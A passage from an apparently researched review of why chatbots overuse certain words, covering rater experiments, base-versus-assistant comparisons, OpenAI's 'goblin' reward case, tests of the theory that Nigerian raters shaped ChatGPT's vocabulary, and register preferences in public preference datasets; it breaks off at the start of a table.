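The pairs containing "nuanced" make the result harder to interpret. Participants chose the higher-scoring text only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained that word, and 54.5 percent of the time when it didn't. The averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs had the word. Juzek and Ward suggest that it stood out and annoyed people, as "delve" had. If so, the preference for the remaining words may be stronger than 52.4 percent. But they hadn't planned to separate these pairs, so a new experiment is needed to confirm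 the pattern. Participants also seemed to dislike the word that increased most between base and instruct, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Both could be true if Meta's raters had liked "nuanced" before it became a cliché, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

Even if participants had shown a clear preference, they could have been responding to sentence patterns rather than to individual words. Juzek and Ward found no consistent difference in style when they read through the pairs, but they accept that a text with more of the words the instruct model overuses may also contain more of the sentence patterns it overuses.

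### Region, age or haste

Suppose that raters do slightly prefer these words. Juzek and Ward leave open three explanations for why.

One possible explanation is the raters' region. Companies have recruited many raters in the Global South, and the words might be more common in the English spoken there. The second experiment can't test this because it had no comparison group in the United States or Britain. If Americans had chosen the same texts equally often, the preference would be widespread and raters' countries would not explain it. Comparing the two experiments can't replace that missing group, because the Indian participants in the first and the mostly African participants in the second read different kinds of text.

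Age is another possible explanation. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed. Language often changes as younger speakers adopt new usages, and chatbots may have sped up a change that was under way. If so, young people in Lagos and London would show the same preference. Participants' average age was 31 in the first experiment and 30 in the second, and neither analysis compared younger people with older ones.

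The third explanation is that raters work through unfamiliar text too quickly to check whether an answer is right, so they may take certain words as a sign that it is good. "Intricate" and "underscore" are common in educated writing and easy to spot. Juzek and Ward doubt that developers used much scientific text in preference learning. They think raters more likely judged academic writing in general, and the habit spread from there to scientific abstracts. If haste is the cause, anyone doing the same job under the same pressure might reward the same words, whatever their country.

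The experiments were poorly suited to testing the haste explanation. Juzek and Ward paid about $15 an hour, and they note that reproducing the stress and low pay of some commercial rating work would be unethical. They also removed 187 of the 400 participants (46.8 percent), a rate they say is in line with earlier online studies. Of these, 158 had failed checks in which a sentence halfway through the text told them to click the left button, 18 more had answered too quickly too often, and 11 had completed too few items. Removing people who click at random makes sense because their answers hide any real preference. But the same rules also remove people who skim, who should rely most on individual words if the haste explanation is correct.

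A better experiment would give the same pairs to people of different ages in several countries and set a tight time limit for half of them. It would also need more pairs, because the small number of texts and people was the main limit on precision. Collecting more choices about the same 30 pairs would help little.

### Evidence from open models

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant shows that a habit appeared during post-training, but not which part of post-training produced it. Llama 3.2 Instruct was trained on example answers, tool use and safety as well as with DPO, a form of preference learning, and Llama 3.2 Base had none of this training. Juzek and Ward argued in 2025 that preference learning was the most plausible cause, because none of the other differences was known to make models overuse words. More recent work with open models casts doubt on their reasoning.

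Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families: Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi. They used 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021 and no longer picked words by hand. From each continuation they took a passage of 50 tokens and recorded whether a word appeared in it. They then calculated how much of the increase was new in the assistant:

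shift = smaller of (assistant − human, assistant − base) − any excess of base over human

If a word appears in 10 percent of human passages, 12 percent of the base model's and 20 percent of the assistant's, the assistant's rate is 8 points above the base model's, and the base model's is 2 points above the human rate. The shift is 8 − 2, or 6 percentage points.

The share of passages containing "furthermore" was 7.7 percentage points higher for the assistants than for the human writers. Its shift was 7.5 points, so almost all of the overuse was absent from the base models. "Highlight" and "crucial" were similar. The assistants overused "suggest" by 9.3 points, but the base models had already overused it by 9.6, before any rater or contractor was involved. Some of the vocabulary that readers associate with chatbots therefore does not come from raters.

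This method is most sensitive to common words, because a rare word can go from 1 to 100 uses per million and barely change the share of passages that contain it. The top words on the list are therefore "these", "to", "research" and "additionally", and Juzek and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate wording that was already typical of scientific prose. Still, their full list of overused words includes 240 of the 291 that an earlier study had collected. Across all words, the assistants were closer to human usage than their base models were in five of the six families. When the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, this reversed in four families.

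*Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) compared the model families on the same texts. The total shift was 73 percent larger for the assistant than for its base model in Falcon, 42 percent larger in OLMo and 19 percent larger in Llama. The developers work in the United States, France, China and the United Arab Emirates, so a single national pool of raters is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although some developers may have trained their models on text from other developers' models.

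Ming and colleagues also looked up where the words came from. In most model families and word classes, the assistants used a larger share of words that English took from French and Latin, such as "enhance", and a smaller share of Germanic ones. English speakers have long associated French and Latin words with formality and status, so the researchers suggest, as one possible reading, a drift towards a "language of prestige". In Llama, however, the overall share of these words fell because the assistant used fewer nouns and adverbs. Educated people in many countries find such words impressive, so the finding is as consistent with raters' haste or schooling as with their region.

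The paper states that its measure cannot separate the effect of example answers from that of preference learning, although its subtitle refers to "preference-stage learning". Separating them requires copies of a model saved after each training stage, which the developers of OLMo and of Tülu, a set of assistants built on Llama, have published. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) applied to each copy a method for removing AI-sounding style, and recorded how far the score from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, then fell. A larger fall means that there was more of this style to remove. For the Tülu copy saved after training on example answers, the score fell sharply, by 51 points for college essays, 56 for fiction and 59 for scientific abstracts. The study concludes that example answers generally introduce the most stable part of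 the style, and that later stages add to it in some genres.

Scientific abstracts, the genre that Juzek and Ward studied, are one of the exceptions. For OLMo's abstracts, the fall was 9.4 points after training on example answers, 22 after DPO and 14 in the final model. Preference learning may therefore matter more for overused words in scientific prose than for chatbot style in general. However, a detector's score is an indirect measure and doesn't show which words or constructions affected it.

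Habits from the example answers also tend to last. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed several of them through Tülu's later stages. DPO and the reinforcement learning after it generally did not remove them, but strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict. The researchers think the preference pairs might explain these changes. OLMo's training data is public, so Juzek and colleagues suggest searching its example answers and preference pairs for the words that the finished model overuses. Such a search could show whether contractors or other models wrote a word like "underscore" into the examples, and how often the answer containing it was preferred.

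### Grammar and phrasing

Vocabulary is only part of chatbot style, and perhaps the part that changes fastest. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues compared human and model texts using grammatical and rhetorical features developed by the linguist Douglas Biber. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), six models each read 500 words of human writing and continued it for another 500, and the researchers counted 66 features. Using only those counts, a classifier correctly identified which of the seven sources (one human, six models) had produced a text 66 percent of the time.

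The study's 2024 preprint found that assistants used present participle clauses at two to five times the human rate. In one sentence about a fight, GPT-4o described a man as "leaning on his agility" and "evading" his opponent's blows. Assistants also used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "commitment" from "commit", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The Llama 3 assistant's writing differed more from human writing than the base model's did, and larger models showed the same differences as smaller ones.

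Later work has found these habits in newer models. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), every model overused both constructions in every kind of text, from conversation to academic writing, except for the Qwen models when they wrote fiction. All the models also used longer words than people did. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared news articles by two generations of models and found less varied grammar, and especially vocabulary, in the newer, instruction-tuned ones. The older models were not instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't separate the effect of post-training from that of a newer generation.

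Models also use this style when they revise other people's writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays revised by three models had 57 to 90 percent more adjectives and 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns than the human drafts, which made the revisions more formal and less personal. Even for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. When people revised essays, the share of any word class typically changed by less than 5 percent.

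These counts describe the models' output and cannot show whether raters liked it. Juzek and Ward's experiments varied vocabulary, so they don't show whether raters liked the grammar either. A preference for individual words would explain little about participle clauses, which can be made from any verb.

### Newer habits, and one that OpenAI traced

Complaints about chatbot prose have moved on from single words like "delve" to whole phrases. Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Antislop*, found that some patterns were more than 1,000 times as frequent in model output as in human text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses the habit of denying one description to replace it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." This figure of speech is old enough that Cicero and Quintilian knew it, so models could have learned it from many speeches and advertisements,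 but that doesn't explain why they use it so much.

OpenAI published an explanation for one recent habit in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). According to the company, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT, mostly in metaphors, rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that two-thirds of the mentions came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5 percent of responses. The company then compared the training scores of answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour answers containing these words.

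As creature words became more frequent in Nerdy answers during training, they also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many of these words in the example answers for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the model's answers become training examples, and the next model uses the word more readily.

OpenAI's case is much better evidence about the source of a word than any outside study of "delve", because the company could inspect the rewards. It shows that a reward can spread an odd word through a model without anyone intending it. The reward served a playful personality feature, and nothing in OpenAI's account connects the mentions of goblins to raters' regional English. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already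 in training by then, so the company added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins.

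## Does the style come from Nigerian English?

No company has explained "delve" the way OpenAI explained "goblin". The best-known explanation comes from a newspaper column by Alex Hern, a technology journalist at the Guardian. In April 2024 he suggested that ChatGPT overuses "delve" because Africans helped to train it and the word is common in Nigerian business English. Researchers have since tested parts of this theory and found little support for it, but their tests were too weak to rule it out.

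### How the theory began

The argument started when Paul Graham, an investor and essayist, wrote on X that he had noticed the word "delve" in an emailed project proposal and took it as a sign that ChatGPT had written the email. He also said that people use certain words only when they are writing and want to sound clever. TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, collected replies from Nigerians, several of whom said "delve" was a normal word in Nigeria and that they had learned such vocabulary at school. One user said that people who grow up where English is not the spoken language often use "written-first" words because they learned English from writing. The novelist Elnathan John recalled that teachers had flogged many Nigerians for speaking local languages in class.

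Hern's column appeared about a week later. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes its central passage. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in the English of England or the United States. He argued that workers in Nigeria gave the models examples in their own English, which produced "an AI system that writes slightly like an African". The same day the column appeared, Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, made a similar case on LinkedIn and wondered whether the elaborate politeness of ChatGPT's emails also came from Nigerian raters. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, called Hern's idea "a pretty solid theory".

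Willison's summary changed the theory slightly. Hern had written about workers who supply example inputs and outputs, so their own words go straight into training. Willison described workers who compare answers and vote for the best one, who can only favour words the model already produces. Most later research has tested Willison's version. Even if it found that Nigerian raters don't prefer "delve", Nigerian contractors could still have written the word into the example answers.

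### What would have to be true

For ratings to have made chatbots sound Nigerian, four things must hold:

- People in Nigeria compared answers for the models in question.
- Their English favours the overused words more than other varieties do.
- They preferred answers containing those words, and did so more than raters elsewhere would have.
- Training turned that preference into a habit of the model.

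The last of these is the easiest to accept, because preference learning can turn a lean of two or three percentage points into a strong habit. There is much less evidence that Nigerians rated answers for the models in question. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors found no Nigerians, and Meta doesn't name its vendors.

The closest evidence on what Nigerian raters prefer is Juzek and Ward's second rater experiment, which was open to people from 29 countries, including Nigeria. The result, 52.4 percent in favour of the overused words, may be due to chance, and the experiment had no American or British group. Juzek and Ward treat the link to raters' dialects as a conjecture that later work has not substantiated.

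Raters may also set aside their own English while they work. Ugwuanyi cites research by Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan on data workers in six countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and India. By Ugwuanyi's account, these workers felt constrained by strict quality rules built on Western norms, and these rules tended to remove their own ways of using English. A rater who says "delve" at home could still mark it down if the guidelines ask for plain language.

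### Counting the words in different Englishes

It is easier to check whether the overused words are typical of Nigerian English, because linguists have built corpora, or large collections of text, for many varieties of English. The International Corpus of English (ICE) contains about a million words for most of the varieties it covers, collected following a common plan. Juzek and Ward searched it for the words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts. They found no variety in which the words were especially common, and concluded that their initial analysis did not support Hern's hypothesis.

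A million words is a small sample for this purpose. "Delves" appears less than once per million words in Wikipedia, so an ICE section might contain one example or none. The whole of ICE has 15 to 17 million words, according to *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, a guide from the website that hosts several large corpora. GloWbE, a corpus of web pages from 20 English-speaking countries, has about 1.9 billion. The guide's search for words typical of one country included only words with at least 60 occurrences there, in at least 20 texts. Finding 60 occurrences of a word used three times per million words would take 20 million words from one country, more than ICE has for all its countries together. Juzek and Ward's search could therefore have missed a moderate difference, although a very large one should have shown up in some of the more common words on their list.

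Ugwuanyi used a bigger source, the News on the Web corpus, which collects online news from 2010 onwards. Between 2018 and 2022, the phrase "delve into" appeared 1.47 to 1.69 times per million words. The rate jumped to 4.68 in 2023 and was 4.38 in 2024. The phrase was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English. Neither Nigerian nor Ghanaian English was near the top.

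This counts against the idea that "delve" is distinctively Nigerian, but it doesn't quite contradict Hern. He compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and was writing about business English, not news. Nigerian journalists could use the phrase less than Malaysian ones and still use it more than Americans do. Ugwuanyi names the leading countries without giving each country's rate, so Hern's comparison remains open. If the ranking includes articles from 2023 and later, it may partly reflect where journalists use chatbots.

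People won't necessarily choose a word in a comparison just because it is common in their country. India is one of the leading countries in Ugwuanyi's count, yet the Indian participants in Juzek and Ward's first experiment tended to reject texts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they associated it with ChatGPT. Raters in 2021 or 2022 would not have made that association, so their preferences are hard to reconstruct now.

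The theory also depends heavily on the choice of "delve", the word at issue in Hern's argument about Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi points to a list of ChatGPT's most frequent favourite words, based on 50,000 responses, in which "delve" ranked only ninth, behind words such as "explore", "captivate" and "tapestry". If raters' regional English explains chatbot vocabulary in general, the other words should show a similar regional pattern, but Juzek and Ward found no such pattern in the words they checked.

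### Two Llamas and a closed platform

The most ambitious test, by Chooi, doesn't depend on single words. It compares two generations of Meta's Llama models, one released before Remotasks closed to Nigerian workers and one after. If Nigerian raters had influenced Llama 2, post-training should have moved it closer to Nigerian English, relative to American English, than it moved Llama 3.1.

Chooi gave the base and assistant versions of both models the prompts from two standard test sets, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and collected about 220,000 to 260,000 words per model. Chooi used the written part of ICE-Nigeria, about 400,000 words, for Nigerian English, and a sample of the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), without its spoken and television texts, for American English. Chooi then counted every pair of neighbouring words, such as "it is" or "of the", and calculated each pair's share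 of each text.

#### Jensen-Shannon distance

To compare two sets of shares, P and Q, Chooi used the Jensen-Shannon distance. It starts by averaging them into a third set, M, and then measures how far each one is from that average:

distance = √[½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which preference learning also uses to keep an assistant close to its starting model. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the two texts use every pair equally often and 1 if they have no pair in common. The distance is the same whichever text comes first.

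Suppose two writers use only the word pairs "it is" and "it's a". One uses "it is" 75 percent of the time, and the other uses it 25 percent of the time. Their average is 50 percent for each pair. Each writer's divergence from that average is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19, and the distance between the writers is the square root of that, about 0.43. Real texts contain many pairs, most of them rare, so even two samples from the same writer would be some distance apart.

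#### The result

For each model, Chooi subtracted the distance to the Nigerian corpus from the distance to the American one. A larger difference means the model is closer to Nigerian English relative to American English.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to US corpus | 0.7062 | 0.7064 |
| Base model to Nigerian corpus | 0.6913 | 0.6915 |
| Gap before post-training | 0.0149 | 0.0149 |
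| Assistant to US corpus | 0.7128 | 0.7224 |
| Assistant to Nigerian corpus | 0.6946 | 0.7091 |
| Gap after post-training | 0.0182 | 0.0133 |
| Change in the gap | +0.0033 | −0.0016 |

The two base models have the same gap, so any difference between the assistants should come from post-training. The gap widened for Llama 2 and narrowed for Llama 3.1, as the theory predicts. Chooi concludes that raters can pass their linguistic style on to a model.

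The distances themselves make this less impressive. Llama 2's assistant ended up 0.0033 further from the Nigerian corpus than its base model was, and 0.0066 further from the American one. It moved towards Nigerian English only relative to American English. Llama 3.1 moved away from both by much more, 0.0176 from the Nigerian corpus and 0.0160 from the American one. Post-training mostly made both models less like either corpus. Chooi gives no margins of error for the distances, so it is hard to tell whether shifts of two or three thousandths would also appear with a different set of prompts.

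Before any rater was involved, both base models were already closer to the Nigerian corpus, by 0.0149, even though Chooi describes the pretraining text as mostly American. That gap is more than four times the shift credited to Nigerian raters, so the measure must reflect something besides nationality.

Genre is a plausible explanation. The American sample includes fiction and magazines, and COCA's texts go back to 1990, while the Nigerian corpus is much smaller and dates from 2014. A chatbot that answers questions writes explanatory prose. If Llama 2's answers were more like a textbook and Llama 3.1's more like a magazine, the gap could widen for Llama 2 and narrow for Llama 3.1 without any Nigerian influence. Chooi acknowledges that the difference in subject matter might explain the result, and suggests adding New Zealand English, since few New Zealanders are likely to have worked as raters.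 That would also help control for genre, because ICE's New Zealand section follows the same plan as its Nigerian one.

Some of the measured change from base model to assistant also comes from the assistant answering the prompt, which a base model often doesn't do. When Chooi's prompt requested a travel blog about Hawaii, the base version of Llama 2 described what a good post should contain. The newer base model, asked about Broadway actors, wrote a few sentences about a street in New York and then repeated them.

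#### What else changed between the models

Meta has not confirmed that Nigerians rated answers for Llama 2. Even if they did, the closure in March 2024 also shut out Kenyan and Pakistani workers, so a real effect of losing raters might not be due to the loss of Nigerians. Chooi left out Llama 3, released in April 2024, because Nigerians might still have worked on it. But Llama 3.1 came out only four and a half months after the closure, and Meta could have reused the earlier ratings for it.

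The models also differ in other ways. Chooi used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. According to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), Meta trained Llama 2's assistant with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Meta used DPO for Llama 3. The example answers also changed, which Chooi lists as a limitation. Because Chooi compared only one model from before the closure with one from after it, any of these changes could have produced the same pattern as a change of raters.

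### Contractions

Chooi also looked for the word pairs behind the shift, and scored each one as follows:

score = (Nigerian share − American share) × (Llama 2's change − Llama 3.1's change)

"Change" is the pair's share in the assistant's text minus its share in the base model's. A pair scores high if Nigerians use it more than Americans and Llama 2's post-training raised its share more than Llama 3.1's did. It also scores high if Americans use it more and Llama 3.1's post-training raised its share more, so Chooi split the top pairs into two lists. The Nigerian and Llama 2 list includes "it is", "is not", "should be" and "such as". The American and Llama 3.1 list includes "it's a", "it's not", "do you", "i was" and "and then".

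Chooi attributes the missing contractions to the influence of Nigerian English. Most Nigerians learn English at school, where teachers stress formality, and a formal style signals education. The missing contractions are more promising evidence than "delve", because the choice between "it is" and "it's" comes up in nearly every answer, so raters would have had thousands of chances to reward one or the other. But a difference in genre would explain the rest of the two lists just as well, since "i was" and "and then" are common in stories, and "such as" and "should be" are common in explanations.

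One objection is that younger Nigerians, who probably did most of the rating, use contractions. In a survey at the University of Jos, 87 percent of students used them in writing. Chooi replies that the survey's existence implies a lingering stigma, and that most of the students who used contractions said it affected their fluency. This reply is not strong, because we can't infer much from teachers' disapproval about which responses a 25-year-old freelancer picks, and the 87 percent figure is direct evidence about younger Nigerians.

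Another objection is that post-training makes all models more formal. Chooi answers that a general drift to formality can't explain why Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions while Llama 2 moved away from them. That is fair, but it shows only that something differed between the two projects. Meta could have told raters or writers to aim for a more conversational tone, or changed who edited the example answers. The score can't distinguish these possibilities from a change in raters' nationality.

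### "Delve" in the two Llamas

The same data allow a direct test of Hern's word. Chooi counted the word pairs that contain "delve", including forms such as "delves".

| Text | Pairs with "delve" | All pairs | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian corpus | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| US corpus | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 assistant | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
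| Llama 3.1 assistant | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

The Nigerian rate is about four times the American one, as Hern's claim would suggest. But it is based on five pairs. A single use of a word can count in two pairs, as the last word of one and the first word of the next, so the number of actual uses may be smaller. Juzek and Ward saw nothing unusual in ICE because they compared its sections with one another. Chooi compared the Nigerian section with a different kind of corpus, so genre may account for part of the difference.

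Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters, used "delve" more than Llama 2. Chooi notes that post-training made the word eight times as frequent in Llama 2 and only six times as frequent in Llama 3.1, which might still favour the theory. But these ratios depend on one "delve" from Llama 2's base model and two from Llama 3.1's. A second from Llama 2's would have cut its ratio from eight to four. The difference between the two assistants' counts, 7 and 12, could also easily be chance. Chooi draws no firm conclusion from the counts, but they show that a model can acquire or keep the habit after Remotasks had left Nigeria. Both assistants also used the word well over twice as often as the Nigerian writers did, so copying Nigerian English would not be enough to explain their rates.

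### Other features of Nigerian English

If raters had passed on their variety of English, other features of it besides "delve" should appear in chatbot prose. Sean Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, accepts the theory for "delve" and considers whether it might also explain em-dashes. He found that they amounted to 0.022 percent of the words in a dataset of Nigerian text, compared with 0.25 to 0.275 percent for dashes in a study of general English punctuation. One dataset is a rough guide, and it may undercount dashes if websites converted them to hyphens. Still, dashes were only about a tenth as common in the Nigerian text, so Nigerian English is unlikely to be the source of chatbots' em-dashes.

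Linguists who study the world's Englishes think the style sounds American, if anything. In a published discussion, *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), Christian Mair of the University of Freiburg reports that models produce only standard American English in formal writing and can't keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. Maria Kuteeva of Stockholm University asked ChatGPT to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English and got something close to Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language that no Nigerian academic would use in a journal. Models can also remove regional features when they rewrite people's text, an effect that *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) set out to measure for Nigerian, Indian and Singaporean English.

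Ryan and colleagues tested models' understanding rather than their writing. They gave models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it, played by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. The base models guessed about equally badly for all three groups. After training on example answers, one model's accuracy rose by 29 points for American players, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. The later preference learning had a much smaller effect. Of the four finished assistants, only the Llama 2 one had learned from human ratings, while the other three had learned from GPT-4's judgements, so the study is better evidence about post-training in general than about Nigerian raters.

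None of this refutes the theory. Formal Nigerian writing shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with formal writing elsewhere, and raters can't add a Nigerian expression that neither answer contains. Nigerian raters could therefore have made a model slightly more formal without making it recognisably Nigerian. But this is a weaker claim, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from that of well-educated raters anywhere.

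### How to settle it

Chooi proposes a cleaner experiment that starts with identical copies of one model, trained on the same example answers, and trains each copy further on ratings from a different English-speaking population. The raters should see the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions and time limits. They should also be of similar age and education, because otherwise a difference between graduates and school-leavers could be mistaken for a difference between countries. Each group's ratings should be used to train several copies, because two training runs on the same data can turn out differently.

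If the copies rated by Nigerians used "delve" or "it is" more than those rated by Americans, and their prose moved towards Nigerian English in particular, Willison's version of the theory would have its first direct support. If the style of all the copies changed in the same way, the raters' countries would not explain the change, and the remaining explanations would be age, haste, schooling and the developers' instructions. Testing Hern's version would require a second round, in which contractors from each country write the example answers.

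Running the rating stage alone would be a good start, and it requires no model training. Suppose one country's raters choose a wording 52.4 percent of the time and another's choose it 50 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 6,800 independent choices from each country. In practice they would need more, because real choices are not fully independent.

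Chooi suggests an easier check using existing models, which is to test whether the Llama models drifted away from Kenyan English between versions but not from Philippine English. Remotasks closed to Kenyans but not to Filipinos, and ICE covers both varieties. No such study appears to have come out by December 2026. The test would still compare only two models, but model size or training method would be less likely to explain different results for Kenyan and Philippine English than for Nigerian and American English.

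## Formality, formatting and dialect in what raters reward

Several large sets of preference data are public, and their ratings come from very different groups: recruited raters, volunteers who try out chatbots, and readers of a web forum. These groups reward different registers. Forum readers favour slang and jokes, for example, while the people recruited to rate chatbots in two well-known projects marked them down. But each group also judged different answers to different questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the people themselves. Regional and ethnic varieties of English raise another problem, because raters rarely see answers written in them.

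### How researchers infer what raters liked

To find out what raters liked, researchers compare winning answers with losing ones. Most studies choose a feature in advance, such as length, and can find only what they set out to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features automatically. It has four steps:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
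2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild that difference from 32 features while using only about four of them for any one pair. Because it can use so few, each feature tends to match one recognisable contrast.
3. Have a language model read five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe the contrast in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the description doesn't fit.
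4. Estimate how the feature relates to raters' choices, using the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = logistic(a + w × feature + c × difference in length)

The weight w shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice. The last term controls for length, so that a preference for long answers isn't mistaken for a preference for the feature.

Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate. If a formal tone adds 9 percentage points, a formal answer beats an informal one of the same length about 54.5 percent of the time. On this scale, the 52.4 percent in Juzek and Ward's second experiment would be a change of 4.8 points. If the tone itself caused the choices, training on a 9-point preference at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a formal answer by about six.

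With four features per pair, the method achieved on average 67 percent of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieved. The share was 93 percent for one dataset but only 30 percent for HH-RLHF, where the features leave out most of what a reward model can learn. The researchers also checked the features against 5,000 choices that raters had explained in their own words. The explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for features picked at random.

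A feature can also predict choices without causing them. In one dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. These answers probably did worse because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. For example, when a beginner asked about building a website, one rejected answer recommended a host that runs on renewable energy.

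### Jokes on Reddit, formality in PRISM

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with a single correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons from 2022. For PRISM, a demographically diverse group talked to 21 models and was encouraged to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. For Community Alignment, raters chose among four answers from one model. The Reddit data consists of users' comments, with upvotes in place of ratings. The other two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tülu 3, are less informative about register.

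| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone, no profanity | +14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone, nothing inflammatory or partisan | +9 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of lists | −48 |

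These features come from separate analyses, so the rows don't measure quite the same things. To compare the datasets more fairly, the researchers had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped strongly on LMArena, but in PRISM it hurt more than any other feature in the comparison.

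HH-RLHF's raters all worked from the United States and PRISM's participants were much more varied, yet both groups marked down jokes and informality. A preference for formal answers is therefore not limited to people who learned English mainly at school. Both groups were assessing a chatbot for a research project. LMArena's users, by contrast, ask whatever they like and vote as they please, and Reddit's readers are browsing discussion threads, where they may be looking for a witty reply. The same person might judge a joke differently depending on the setting.

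Raters given the same instructions can produce very different data if the answers they compare differ in different ways. Community Alignment, like PRISM, told its raters to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from many models, which differed in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment told a single model to write four answers with diverse values, so the answers differed in subject matter but shared much the same style. Its raters therefore had little chance to express any strong views they had about formality.

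### How often answers differ, and how much raters care

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured these two things separately. They listed 40 traits and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark which answer in a pair showed more of each trait, or that the two didn't differ. They then calculated three numbers:

- Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait than the other.
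- Cohen's kappa measures how well the trait matches the raters' choices in those pairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Here it equals twice the share of pairs in which raters picked the answer with more of the trait, minus 1.
- Strength is relevance multiplied by kappa.

Relevance, which measures how often the answers being compared differed in a feature, is 0.60 for bold and italic text on LMArena and 0.02 in PRISM. When the answers did differ, PRISM's raters picked the one with more bold or italic text 67.5 percent of the time, and LMArena's voters did so 56.5 percent of the time. Strength is still higher for LMArena, at 0.08 against 0.01, because the difference comes up much more often there. A reward model would therefore have far more opportunity to learn this preference from LMArena's votes, even though LMArena's voters showed it less consistently.

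The table gives the same figures for traits of tone. The last two columns convert kappa back into percentages.

| Trait | Answers differ, LMArena | Answers differ, PRISM | Raters pick more of it, LMArena | Raters pick more of it, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic text | 60% | 2% | 56.5% | 67.5% |
| Formal language | 46% | 59% | 53% | 64.5% |
| Casual language | 12% | 17% | 60% | 35% |
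| Politeness | 42% | 58% | 50.5% | 63% |
| Confident statements | 43% | 44% | 61.5% | 61% |

PRISM's answers differed in formality more often than LMArena's, and its raters cared more about those differences. LMArena's voters were almost indifferent to formal language and politeness.

Voters also appear to like both formal and casual language. The two percentages come from different sets of pairs, so they don't strictly conflict, but Movva and colleagues found a strong preference for informality on the same site. Length may explain the difference. Movva and colleagues adjusted for it and Findeis and colleagues did not, so if formal answers tend to be longer, voters' preference for long answers would have favored them.

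Judgements of tone are also less reliable than those of formatting. In a separate comparison of chatbots, Findeis and colleagues measured how much more casual GPT-5.1 was than GPT-4o. The strength was 0.03 with Gemini as the judge and 0.63 with a Claude model. Small differences in how much raters like "casual" answers therefore mean little.

### The same answers, different raters

Isolating the effect of the raters requires different people to judge the same pairs. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs, comes close. Two people classed as experts, two classed as non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair. Findeis and colleagues divided the human judgements into four sets, two from each group, and calculated the strength of each trait in each set.

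| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
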